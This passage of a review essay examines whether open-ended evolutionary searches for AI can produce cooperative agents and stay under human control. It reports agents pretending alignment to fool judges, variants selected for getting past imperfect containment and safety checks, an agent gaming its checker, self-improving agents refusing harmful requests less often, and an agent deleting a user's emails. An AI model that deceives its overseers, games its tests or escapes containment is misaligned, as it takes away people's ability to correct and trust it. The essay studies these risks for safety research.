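Biologists call this Hamilton's rule when r stands for genetic relatedness, but kinship is only one way to satisfy it. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* (Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues, 2021) collects several versions that replace r with another quantity. In one, agents interact only with their k neighbours in a large, sparse network, and 1/k replaces r. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, satisfying the rule would require each agent to have fewer than three neighbours.

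Hamilton's rule also holds in more complex systems. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) evolved simulated robots that worked in groups of eight, pushing food items to a wall. Each robot had a neural network with 33 evolved connection weights, which controlled its wheels and determined whether it kept the reward for an item or gave it to the other seven. The researchers varied r by changing the number of clones in each group, and b and c by changing the value of the food. They tested 25 combinations, each in 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots, for 500 generations. Altruism evolved whenever r was greater than c/b and almost disappeared whenever r was smaller.

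This is good evidence that a designer can predict cooperation in a simple world. It is less useful for an AI-GA, because the search would generate the worlds, and nobody would know the costs and benefits of helping in each one. Under the wrong conditions, agents could also evolve to actively avoid helping. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots that evolved with unrelated partners helped them less often than they would have by chance.

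### Evolving a concern for others

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved agents that also learned during their lives, unlike Waibel's robots, whose networks were fixed. This is closer to what an AI-GA would produce. Five agents at a time, drawn from a population of 50, played one of two games for 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, agents earned a point for each apple they collected, but apples grew only if an agent left the field to clean a polluted water supply, which earned nothing. In Harvest, apples grew back only near other apples, so agents that picked them too quickly ruined the orchard. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

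Each agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from

total reward = own points + u(recent points of all five agents)

where u is a very small neural network whose weights the outer search evolved. Depending on those weights, an agent could find other agents' success rewarding, unpleasant or irrelevant.

| Choice of partners | Reward network u | Group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
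| Random | One per agent | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Similarly cooperative | None | No better than random partners |
| Similarly cooperative | One per agent | Very high in both |
| Random | One shared by all five | Very high in both |

To match similarly cooperative agents, the system ranked them by their recent behaviour, such as how long they had spent cleaning. That requires an honest measure of cooperativeness, which a designer may not have. (Agents might do some of this work themselves. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) cites earlier work in which selfish learners came to cooperate when they could select their partners.)

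The shared network avoids the problem by combining two other levers. All five players in a game had the same reward network, which determined their preferences, and the search copied reward networks according to the group's total score. It copied the rest of each agent, including the weights that controlled its actions, according to that agent's own score.

Agents could fine one another in every version, including those that failed, so the power to punish was not enough to produce cooperation. Meeting similar partners was not enough either. Wang and colleagues think the reward networks helped partly because they turned a distant benefit to the group into an immediate reward for the individual. A small penalty for thirst helped Singh's agents learn the value of water in much the same way.

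The researchers could also inspect the evolved preferences. In Cleanup, the shared network mostly made other agents' success rewarding. In Harvest, it had two strong components with opposite signs, perhaps because agents also needed to stop others from taking too much. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that two preferences had similarly distinct roles in learning agents. Altruistic preferences led the agents to contribute, and fairness preferences made the contributions mutual.

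This is better evidence than cooperative behaviour alone, because the agents learned partly from the benefit to others. But they had perfect information about one another's rewards. Wang and colleagues suggest adding noise, or even deception, as a next step.

### Which rivals an agent has to beat

Later experiments suggest that cooperation can depend on details a designer might easily overlook. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models played a game in which a group must collect enough contributions to avoid a likely loss. Everyone in a group succeeds or fails together, so whoever contributes least always ends up ahead of the others. When selection compared models only within one small group, it favoured the lowest contributor. With a 90% risk of loss, groups of models selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random.

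In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection favoured a different model at moderate and high risk. The favoured model could also change if selection was weak or the researchers removed one of the candidates. A designer who wants cooperation should therefore be careful about ranking agents against a few close rivals, but the experiment doesn't show that larger populations are always better.

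*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an open-ended search. The experiment starts with 16,384 programs, each 32 random bytes of machine code, and repeatedly joins them in pairs. Nothing scores the programs, and they have no command for copying themselves, so a program reproduces only if it contains code that overwrites its partner. Every instruction uses a unit of energy. A program can take energy from its partner, but 20% of that energy is lost, and the program with more energy tends to run faster.

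A program gains more energy in any single encounter by stealing than by not stealing, yet stealing became rare even when the programs met at random and could not remember earlier partners. According to Jha and colleagues, programs that steal drain the energy that both programs run on and often fail to finish copying themselves. Programs that don't steal build up reserves, run faster and can overwrite a thief before it has finished. The environment therefore selects against stealing without anyone having to detect it.

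The designers still chose the conditions that made this possible. They excluded perfectly efficient theft because it would have turned the world into pure competition. When they distributed energy unevenly, programs that met only their neighbours stayed complex and had plenty of energy, but programs that met at random collapsed into simpler ones with less energy.

The same selection environment can also have opposite effects on different agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave language-model agents 10 units each and doubled whatever one agent gave another. The most successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation increased over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed unreliably with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. They point out that selection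 may not have caused these trends, since a model might drift towards more or less generous strategies whenever it writes new ones.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 9% to 14% of language-model agents' actions were attacks when the agents had to compete to survive. The attacks stopped when all the agents survived but had to attract mates to reproduce. Mate choice might be a gentler form of selection, but prior training could also explain the result. The models had read a great deal of human writing about courtship, and agents that evolved without such training would not know that attacking a potential mate is a bad idea.

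### When helping people pays

In November 2026, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, published a theorem about when selection favours AI systems that help people. They call an AI "aligned" if it provides a service to people at some cost to its own reproduction, whatever its motives. Their assumptions are as follows:

1. In each AI generation there is a probability p of a shock, such as a failure of shared hardware, that affects every AI at once. Shocks in different generations are independent.
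2. In a normal generation, a self-directed AI leaves m copies of itself and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c). After a shock, either kind leaves h_A copies without human help.
3. People help an aligned AI with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, where s is at least 1/2. Their help adds mB copies in a normal generation and h_H after a shock.
4. Each AI lineage is very large, and its members independently choose the aligned action with the same inherited probability f.

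Let r = 2s − 1, the difference between an aligned AI's chance of receiving help and a self-directed one's. If h_H is greater than zero, the value of f that grows fastest in the long run is:

- 0, if s = 1/2, so that people help both kinds equally;
- 1, if s > 1/2 and rB ≥ c;
- otherwise, a value from 0 to 1 that depends on how useful human help is after a shock.

The condition rB ≥ c has the same form as the rule for the donation game. Suppose alignment reduces the number of copies an AI leaves by a tenth and human rewards increase it by three tenths. B is again three times c, so r must be at least 1/3. People would therefore have to help aligned AIs at least two thirds of the time and self-directed ones at most one third of the time.

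AIs that make people richer might enable people to support more AI. But if self-directed lineages gain as much from this as aligned ones, the aligned ones spend effort without gaining a selective advantage. This is equivalent to cooperators meeting partners at random.

In the third case, alignment works as insurance. If people give no rewards in normal times and only restore AIs after shocks, the best value is

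f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Take a 2% chance of a shock and a 10% cost of alignment. Even if people never help the wrong AI and no AI can recover by itself, f is only 0.2. It falls to zero if s drops to about 0.86, or if the AIs can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can.

Both requirements could fail over time. AIs may become better at restoring themselves, and people may have little reason to tell the two kinds apart if they can enjoy the benefits of alignment without doing so. Lo and Zhao also show that selection can favour some alignment but too little for humans to survive. They present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the real values are hard to estimate.

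The designer of a closed simulation has more control over selection than people in general do, because agents there can't copy themselves unless the designer allows it. The outcome would then depend most on how accurately a person or system scores the agents.

### Breeding for tameness

People can also choose directly which animals breed. In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes that were the least fearful of humans and the least aggressive towards them. The tame line became friendlier to people, and *Being a Dog*, a review of research on domestication, reports that it also had much lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol. So selection on behaviour changed the foxes' physiology as well as how they acted during a test.

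However, the foxes came from Canadian farms where, according to the same review, breeders had already selected for docility for more than 50 generations. Lord and colleagues argued in 2019 that some of the physical changes attributed to Belyaev's experiment had appeared before it started. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* supports this claim for skull shape. Wild foxes differed more from both the tame and the unselected farmed foxes than those two groups differed from each other, though the samples were small.

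The main result still holds despite this criticism, because the tame foxes can be compared with farmed foxes not selected for tameness. But the criticism weakens the claim that 30 generations are enough. Counting the earlier selection, the total may be more than 80 generations, and an AI-GA's agents could start from something much less suitable than a farmed fox.

An environment can do some of this selection without a breeder. *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* (Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues, 2025) simulated wolves that could eat either wild food or scraps from human settlements. Wolves that were more tolerant of humans were better at getting the scraps. In some runs, a separate group of human-tolerant animals emerged within 15,000 simulated years. The study shows only that dogs could have evolved this way in the time available. A designer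 could imitate this process by putting resources where only agents that behave well around people can get them. But the resulting agents might do well near people without having any particular concern for them, as rats do.

Breeding agents by hand would be slow in a search with millions of them. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest guiding the search with machine-learning models of human preferences, as developers already do when training language models. They also propose training a controller to adjust the incentives of a simulated world until the world produces the agents people asked for. Training such a controller would show how far anyone can steer the search, but people would still have to specify exactly what they wanted.

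### Would their concern extend to people?

Agents can cooperate with each other without any concern for humans. The reward networks in Cleanup and Harvest had inputs only for the five players, so a human's welfare could not have affected the agents' rewards. Jha and colleagues likewise warn that "cooperation does not mean harmlessness", since even programs that never steal still reproduce by overwriting others.

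Designers could include people, or simulated stand-ins for them, in the worlds and let them reward agents that treat them well. Lo and Zhao's theorem describes one situation in which this would work. But it works because the people can repay the agents, and an ethical agent would also help people who can't.

Selection might still produce such an agent by accident. Liking other people's success in general is simpler than calculating who will return a favour. Human sympathy for strangers and animals may have begun this way, as a proxy that went beyond its original use. Ecoffet and colleagues write that researchers need to find out, among other things, how human morality evolved and how likely evolution was to produce it. Without those answers, a designer can't know which pressures to copy.

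Selection between groups could produce agents that cooperate within their group but are hostile to outsiders, which is a serious problem for a designer who relies on it. When groups compete, an agent can help its own group by harming another. If a search copies the higher-scoring of two groups, lowering the rival's score by ten points helps a group as much as raising its own by ten.

Designers can reduce that pressure. Wang and colleagues ran each game in a separate arena and drew new players every time, so no group could gain by attacking another. Waibel and colleagues gave their robots no way to recognise relatives, so the robots shared with everyone in the group or with nobody. However, with these precautions the agents never met outsiders, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how they would treat them. A simple first test would be to add a few unfamiliar agents to the finished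 worlds, giving them something worth taking and no means of retaliation.

### Selecting for good appearances

In Harris's model, selection can favour AIs that deceive their evaluators. Lo and Zhao use a separate model of human control to examine how punishment affects this. In their model, people reduce an AI's copies by a fraction π if they judge it to be self-directed. They judge wrongly a tenth of the time, and pretending to be aligned always fools them. An AI loses 10% of its copies if it is genuinely aligned, 15% if it pretends to be aligned, and 20% if it escapes human control.

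| Penalty π | Copies left: openly self-directed | Aligned | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 87% | 85% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 82% | 85% | 80% |

A weak penalty makes open selfishness worthwhile, while a very severe one favours pretending to be aligned, because judges sometimes punish aligned AIs by mistake but never punish pretenders. Only penalties between about 0.12 and 0.56 favour real alignment.

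More accurate judges would help a great deal. With these costs, no penalty would be too severe if judges were wrong less than one time in 18. But this holds only if pretending to be aligned costs more than being aligned. If pretending cost less than 10%, pretenders would do better than aligned AIs at any penalty and any level of accuracy.

The main question is therefore how easily an agent can pretend to be cooperative or ethical. A fox probably can't fake tameness all its life, and a robot with 33 connection weights can't plan a deception. A more capable agent might be able to pretend easily, so the successes with foxes and simple robots are weak evidence about the agents that would matter most. Designers could make pretending less worthwhile by testing agents often and making the tests hard to distinguish from ordinary life, since an agent that has to behave well nearly all the time gains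 little from behaving badly the rest of the time.

### Outside the simulated world

Even a sincerely cooperative agent may not behave well outside the environment it evolved in. Cleanup and Harvest required different social preferences, so an agent that evolved in one might behave badly in the other. Both also let agents see everyone's rewards directly, which they couldn't do in the real world. An agent whose concern for others depended on that information would need another way to tell how people were doing, and it might learn to rely on smiles or polite messages.

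Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks of open-ended search to come from unexpected failures when agents move from simulation to reality. They suggest that researchers could study these failures with few resources by evolving agents in a rough simulation and testing them in a more accurate one that stands in for the real world. For cooperative agents, the second simulation should also contain new kinds of conflict, since more realistic physics alone wouldn't show whether their concern for others carries over.

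If the agents continue to copy themselves and compete after release, selection continues too. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which people stop penalising self-directed AIs and help them as much as aligned ones. If alignment reduces the number of copies an AI makes by 5%, shocks are rare, and there are 50 AI generations in each human one, they calculate that the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed AIs would fall to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation. A developer could avoid this by releasing only fixed copies and deciding which ones to replace, but the agents' good behaviour would then depend on people keeping control of the copying.

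## Can an open-ended search be kept under control while it runs?

Even a carefully designed environment may produce unexpected agents, so people may also need to steer or stop a search while it runs. Ecoffet and colleagues see a tension between creativity and control, which they illustrate with two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. The second society would probably make much less progress, but the first might publish a better way to make biological weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues don't know how to design a system that gets most of the benefits with little of the risk.

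### Novel but learnable

Sheth and colleagues use the definition of open-endedness from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which requires a system's products to be both novel and learnable to an observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the average error that an observer who has watched the system up to time t makes in predicting its product at a later time T. The products are novel if, for a fixed t, every product is followed by a later one with a larger error, and learnable if, for a fixed T, the error falls as t increases.

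A television showing random static isn't open-ended, because an observer who has learned that every pattern is equally likely has nothing left to learn. A television that keeps switching at random between unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Someone supervising a search mainly needs to predict its next product, and neither condition settles how hard that is. The error is ℓ(t, t + 1). Each of the following formulas satisfies both conditions:

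| ℓ(t, T) | Error on the next product as the search goes on |
|---|---|
| √T − √t | Shrinks towards zero |
| T − t | Stays the same |
| T² − t² | Grows without limit |

An open-ended search could become easier or harder to supervise as it runs. If it became harder, people who reviewed it once a week would be more surprised each week. Hughes and colleagues call open-ended systems "increasingly unpredictable by design", but this may be true only for an observer who has stopped watching. How predictable a system seems also depends on what the observer counts as an error. Someone who predicts only the agents' scores could do so very well and still be surprised by everything else the agents do.

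People can also lose the ability to learn from a search. If its products become too complex for them to follow, the search stops being open-ended for them, even if an AI with a better memory could still learn from it. Hughes and colleagues therefore think a search has to keep people informed to be useful as well as safe.

So far, open-ended systems have tended to stop producing anything new before they became hard to control. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, began to level off after about a month of training. Present systems are easier to control only because they aren't very open-ended.

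### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Each of their agents consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The search improves the code in a cycle:

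1. A control program picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains one simple agent.
2. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The control program tests the new agent on coding tasks. It archives the agent, even if it scores worse than its parent, unless it can no longer edit code.

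The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four such offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only a fifth but has none gets about 0.05, so weak agents still have a real chance.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. A human programmer might have thought of the improvements, such as a more precise editing tool and making several attempts before choosing the best.

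Narrower versions of the search did worse on SWE-bench. A version that always built on the newest agent reached 23%, and one that always built on the best agent reached 39.7%. Since a search with fewer branches is easier to follow, this is some evidence for the tension between creativity and control. But these versions weren't designed to be safer, and part of the difference may be luck.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits their effect on other systems, with time limits and little network access. The archive recorded every change, so people could review it or return to an earlier version. The researchers monitored the agents and found no harmful behaviour, although the program automatically selected which agents to keep. The search produced fewer than six new agents a day, so one person could probably have read every change.

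In a side experiment, researchers used the search to stop a language model from reporting that it had used a tool when it hadn't. One lineage got a perfect score of 2 after only two changes, without solving the problem, while another made real progress and scored 1.67. A search that selected only by score would have favored the false solution. The archive showed which change was responsible, but somebody had to notice that the perfect score was wrong. This kind of gaming was more common when the agents could see the code that checked them.

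### How safety declines in agents that improve themselves

A search can also weaken a safety property that nobody is measuring. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through SWE-bench for three rounds and keep notes on the strategies it learned. Its underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change. In a test of harmful coding requests, the agent refused 99.4% without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so more than half of the requests it didn't refuse when it had the notes still failed.

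Nobody had tried to corrupt this agent, and its notes came from ordinary software repairs. But comparing the agent with and without notes doesn't show what in the notes caused the decline. A test with unrelated notes of the same length would show whether the strategies mattered or any long text would have had a similar effect.

Shao and colleagues also tested models that trained themselves on coding problems of their own making. They measured safety every ten steps over 200 steps and found that it gradually declined. Regular tests can catch a gradual decline like this, which a developer who tests only at the start would miss.

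In another experiment, agents consulted records of which past actions had gone well. A customer-service agent might learn from these that refunds lead to good ratings, and offer refunds nobody asked for. In 40 similar cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro favored what had worked before over the interests of users or the business more than 60% of the time. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the experiment shows that models are vulnerable to misleading experience but doesn't measure how often they acquire it.

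In the version of their paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Sheth and colleagues describe a failure outside the laboratory. A user had told an agent running on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents, to ask before acting. The agent lost that instruction when it compressed its memory, and began deleting the user's emails. The user couldn't stop it remotely.

None of these systems was an AI-GA, and most involved one agent instead of a population. They are evidence of what can happen to a safety property when the improvement process does not account for it. Accuracy fell in a similar way in the market that charged agents for every token.

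Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, sort such problems into six kinds, which can overlap:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent drift | A research agent begins to prefer publishable findings to independent replication |
| Accumulating errors | A mistaken summary becomes the basis for reusable skills |
| Contaminated experience | An agent stores a strategy without the conditions that made it safe |
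| Erosion of safety properties | A model becomes more capable but refuses harmful requests less reliably |
| Distorted selection | An evaluator overlooks broken permissions and favours updates that break them |
| Inheritance and spread | A successor picks up an unsafe trait from training data that an earlier model wrote |

They also distinguish five places where a change can persist or take effect: an agent's memory and tools, its weights, the tests and feedback, the underlying hardware and software, and the process that produces future updates. The last would be especially important in an AI-GA, because a bad change to the procedure for approving skills could affect every later update, not just the tasks that use a particular skill.

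Gong and colleagues recommend testing individual versions, the changes between them, long sequences of changes, and whole families of descendants. They also give a formula for how far selection itself favours risk. Suppose candidate k makes up a share q_k of the proposals and p_k of those selected, and has risk r_k. The shift is

Σ p_k r_k − Σ q_k r_k

If a search proposes two equally common updates, with harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%, and always picks the second, selection raises the average rate from 20% to 30%, a shift of 10 percentage points. To measure this shift, developers have to keep and test the candidates the search rejected.

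The taxonomy is useful as a list of problems to look for, but it isn't evidence that they all happen. Many of the studies behind it examined only one round of training. Gong and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that the studies they cite on intent drift don't by themselves show drift over successive updates.

### Containment as a selection pressure

Sandboxing is one of the more attractive safeguards because it leaves a search free to be creative inside the sandbox. But people run a search to use what it produces, so some of its output eventually has to leave the sandbox. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue, by analogy with antibiotics, that imperfect containment may favour whatever gets past it.

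A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose each agent makes b copies of itself and each copy has a probability e of getting past the controls. The agent's line grows if

b × e > 1

Suppose each agent makes 20 copies of itself (b = 20). If the controls stop 99% of ordinary copies, an ordinary agent leaves 0.2 successors on average, and its line soon dies out. If they stop only 90% of the copies of a rare variant, that variant leaves two successors on average, and its numbers double every generation. The total number of agents would fall at first, which would look like success, and then rise again. By then, nearly all of them would be the variant that the controls are worse at stopping.

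If b were only 8, however, the variant would leave 0.8 successors on average and would probably die out too. Whether imperfect containment breeds agents that escape therefore depends on whether the search can produce a variant that still leaves more than one successor on average. Developers can make such a variant less likely by restricting copying as well as improving the barrier.

Selection of this kind can also happen in a sealed sandbox if agents must pass a safety check before they become parents. Suppose the check catches ordinary agents 1% of the time and never catches a certain variant that is just as dangerous. The variant gains little in one generation, but over 1,000 generations its numbers relative to the ordinary agents grow about 23,000-fold. Removing the dangerous agents that the check finds is still better than leaving them in, but passing the check becomes weaker evidence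 of safety the longer the search selects for it.

Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that evolve alongside the search, so that agents would not be adapting to a fixed check. However, Gong and colleagues warn that attackers and defenders that adapt to each other can become specialised, leaving other kinds of attack untested. A changing overseer also makes it harder to tell whether the agents have become safer or the standard has changed. Developers can find out by having the old and new overseers score the same saved agents.

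### Records and human reviewers

A record of lineages lets people trace a bad trait to the change that introduced it and restart the search from an earlier point. Gong and colleagues want such records to include each change's test results, any new permissions, and everything that later depended on the change.

Going back may not undo the damage, though, because deleting a faulty agent won't correct any agents that have already trained on its output. The record also shows only how a fault could have spread. Two descendants might share it because they inherited it, or because both encountered the same misleading task. And a record is useful only if people can understand it. The changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine were Python code, but an AI-GA's changes might be millions of altered weights in an unfamiliar architecture.

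People could also select the parents themselves, as Belyaev did with foxes, but a large search produces too many candidates for a person to judge. In the altruism experiment by Waibel and colleagues, each population had 1,600 robots in each of 500 generations, or 800,000 in total. At one minute per robot, judging them all would take a person more than 13,000 hours, or over six years of full-time work.

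Ecoffet and colleagues therefore want to know which kinds of human input make the most difference. They cite an early experiment in which human choices made novelty search more efficient. Novelty search rewards agents for behaving differently from earlier ones. Whether human input can also make the results safer is an open question. A model of human preferences could judge the remaining agents, but the search would then select agents that the model rates highly, even where its ratings are wrong.

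Sheth and colleagues propose layers of oversight, in which monitors that use little compute screen every agent and pass doubtful cases to more thorough monitors. This would leave few enough agents for people to review, but they would miss any dangerous agents that the first layer had wrongly cleared. Inspecting a random sample of the cleared agents would reveal common mistakes but probably not rare ones.

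### Searching without running dangerous agents

Some agents might do harm as soon as anyone runs them, even in a test. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search could find good agents without ever evaluating a catastrophic one, and what trade-offs this would involve. They suggest a simple benchmark in which a search must discover as many new ways of moving as possible without trying any that crash into a wall. In a harder version, the search gets lists of wanted and unwanted kinds of result, and must produce excellent examples of the wanted kinds without discovering good examples of the unwanted ones.

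Controlling an open-ended search while it runs requires predicting which agents are dangerous before running them. These predictions are likely to be least reliable for agents unlike any seen before, which are what an open-ended search is supposed to produce. A long search also gives the predictor many chances to fail. Sheth and colleagues mention FunSearch, which needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins. If a predictor had a one-in-a-million chance of letting a catastrophic candidate through at each iteration, the chance of at least one such mistake in a search that long would be about 63%.

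They also suggest exploring only within a small distance, ε, of behaviour already known to be safe. If the set of known safe behaviours never grows, the search will soon run out of new behaviours to find. If it grows whenever a new behaviour passes a test, 1,000 steps could take the search as far as 1,000ε from where it started. Safety would then depend on the test at each step. Small steps could still help, because people would have more chances to notice a problem before it became serious.

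### Limits on copying and self-modification

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people can end reproduction by stopping the control program. In an AI-GA that rewarded survival and replication, the agents might copy themselves inside their world. Limiting their number wouldn't stop selection, since they would compete for the available places, perhaps more fiercely. It would be more useful to prevent copies from leaving that world without permission from a system outside it.

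Rana and Singh's five properties suggest ways to notice a loss of control before it is complete. A developer could measure how many copies agents make without approval, or how many of an agent's changes its successors keep, and pause the search if either number passed a set limit. These counts are easier to agree on than whether a system has become an ecosystem.

It is hard to know where to set the limits. Tierra's programs copy themselves, inherit changes, mutate and compete without anyone scoring them, so Tierra would exceed almost any threshold on those four properties. It is harmless because the programs are very simple and have no access to the outside world. A sensible threshold would therefore have to be based on the four properties together and on what the agents can do. If a population had the same properties but highly capable agents, safety would depend mostly on the sandbox.

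Developers can also restrict what agents may modify. Gong and colleagues argue that a system that proposes an update shouldn't also approve it, and that changes to the evaluator need approval from an authority that the update can't alter. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not change how the search chose parents or maintained the archive. But Zhang and colleagues fixed those rules because their computing budget was limited, and they suggest letting later versions rewrite them to speed up improvement.

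Some successors already guide the search differently. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine measures the productivity of a clade, meaning an ancestor and its descendants. Measuring a clade's safety in a similar way might be valuable, because a change can be harmless in the agent that makes it but cause trouble several generations later.

### Does control have to cost speed or novelty?

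Sheth and colleagues argue that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. Many of the measures above do slow or narrow a search. But hiding the checking code from agents reduced gaming in the Darwin Gödel Machine with no obvious loss of speed or novelty. The trade-off may apply only to a search that is already as well designed as possible, and probably no current search is.

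Accepting a slower search is most justified when improvements arrive faster than people can assess them. Lo and Zhao warn that risks could then become poorly understood and difficult to reverse. They recommend independent scrutiny of the evaluation criteria, and broader safety tests before a system keeps an improvement or anyone deploys it at scale.

Sheth and colleagues consider the objection that safety measures may be ineffective, or so restrictive that they destroy the benefits of open-ended search. They reply that they want people to analyse the risks before deployment, and to explore more slowly in fields such as drug discovery than in art or games, rather than restrict development broadly. This leaves open what a developer should do if the analysis finds that nobody can control a particular search. Sheth and colleagues also reject the idea that cooperation among agents will make a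 search regulate itself, because cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a long, loosely constrained run.

### Forking a search

How well anyone can steer a search depends partly on how much of its outcome is due to chance. Ecoffet and colleagues propose splitting a running search into copies with different random numbers. This test would measure the role of chance, because the copies share the same history up to the split and any later differences come from chance and its consequences.

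The idea resembles the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of "replaying life's tape", and biologists have done something like it with bacteria. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment, one of twelve populations of *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after more than 30,000 generations. When his team restarted that population from samples frozen at different times, the ability evolved again in only a few cases, mostly from the later samples, apparently because those bacteria already had changes that made it more likely.

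Developers could copy a search at several points and let the copies run separately. If copies made in the first week ended up very different from one another, but copies made in the fourth week ended up much the same, the events that determined the outcome probably happened in between. Close supervision would be most valuable during that period.

By 2020, researchers had studied the role of chance in evolutionary programs, but according to Ecoffet and colleagues, that work didn't address safety or control, or use recent open-ended algorithms. Zhang and colleagues later came fairly close to filling this gap when they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times on Polyglot, in effect forking the search at the very beginning. The average score was 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so performance was quite repeatable. However, they compared only the scores, and agents with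 the same score can differ in nearly everything that matters for safety.

A fuller test would also vary the incentives. Researchers might fork a search into 20 copies, give ten of them one incentive and ten another, and measure how often the resulting agents deceive each other. If V_incentive is the variation between the two groups and V_chance is the variation within them, the share of the outcome that the designer controls is roughly

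V_incentive / (V_incentive + V_chance)

The closer the share is to 1, the more the agents' deceptiveness depended on the incentive rather than on luck. Even a high share wouldn't rule out rare disasters. If none of ten copies produced a dangerous agent, the chance of the next copy producing one could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Forking a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine into 20 copies at its halfway point would cost about $230,000 at the original prices, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. But a search big enough to produce general AI might use most of its makers' computing power, leaving too little for a second copy. The makers would have to fork smaller searches of different sizes instead and see whether the designer's share of control is smaller in the larger ones.

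## Could simulated agents suffer on the way to general intelligence?

Controls on a running search mainly protect people from its agents, but the search could also harm the agents. Clune pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of animal suffering, and he asked whether it would be ethical to create an algorithm that did the same in simulation. He wondered whether people should ban research into such algorithms and concentrate on AI-GAs that involve no suffering. He expected many readers to dismiss this as science fiction, and wrote that raising it was a risk to his career.

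Agents built by hand might suffer too, but AI-GAs raise a further worry because their search finds a capable agent by producing a very large number of failed ones, in some designs by letting them struggle to survive. Small systems of this kind already exist. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated world where agents with neural networks must learn to survive and have evolved simple forms of communication, agriculture and tool use.

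The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a related problem "mind crime". According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, this happens when an AI contains morally relevant computations and treats them badly. For example, an AI might simulate people to study human psychology and then destroy them. In an AI-GA, the people running the search would be responsible, not an AI. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime* uses the term more broadly, for the potential abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds. This broader meaning would cover both cases.

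### Can such agents feel anything?

*Felt unpleasantness* (2021) defines suffering as being in conscious states that feel bad. By this definition, an agent that avoids damage but isn't conscious doesn't suffer, even if it looks desperate.

Functionalists think a mind depends on how a system processes information, not on what the system is made of. Clune leans toward this view. He imagines simulating a human brain and body, down to each subatomic particle, and thinks the simulation would probably feel what the original feels. If he is right, some simulated beings could suffer. But an evolved agent would be far less like a human than this simulation would be, so the thought experiment doesn't show that the agents in an AI-GA would feel anything.

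On the biological view, consciousness depends on particular properties of living brains, such as their electrochemistry. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a current version that ties consciousness to being alive. Supporters of such views often say that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. On their view, an AI-GA's agents might eat, age and die in their world, but this would only be simulated life. Functionalists reply that a simulated calculation is a real calculation. The dispute is largely about whether feeling is more like wetness or calculation in this respect.

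In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) rejects the biological view. He argues that a machine running the same algorithms as a human brain would be just as puzzled about why it has experiences, so electrochemistry doesn't explain the puzzlement. This is a good point about what the machine would say, but someone who holds the biological view can accept it and still deny that the machine feels anything.

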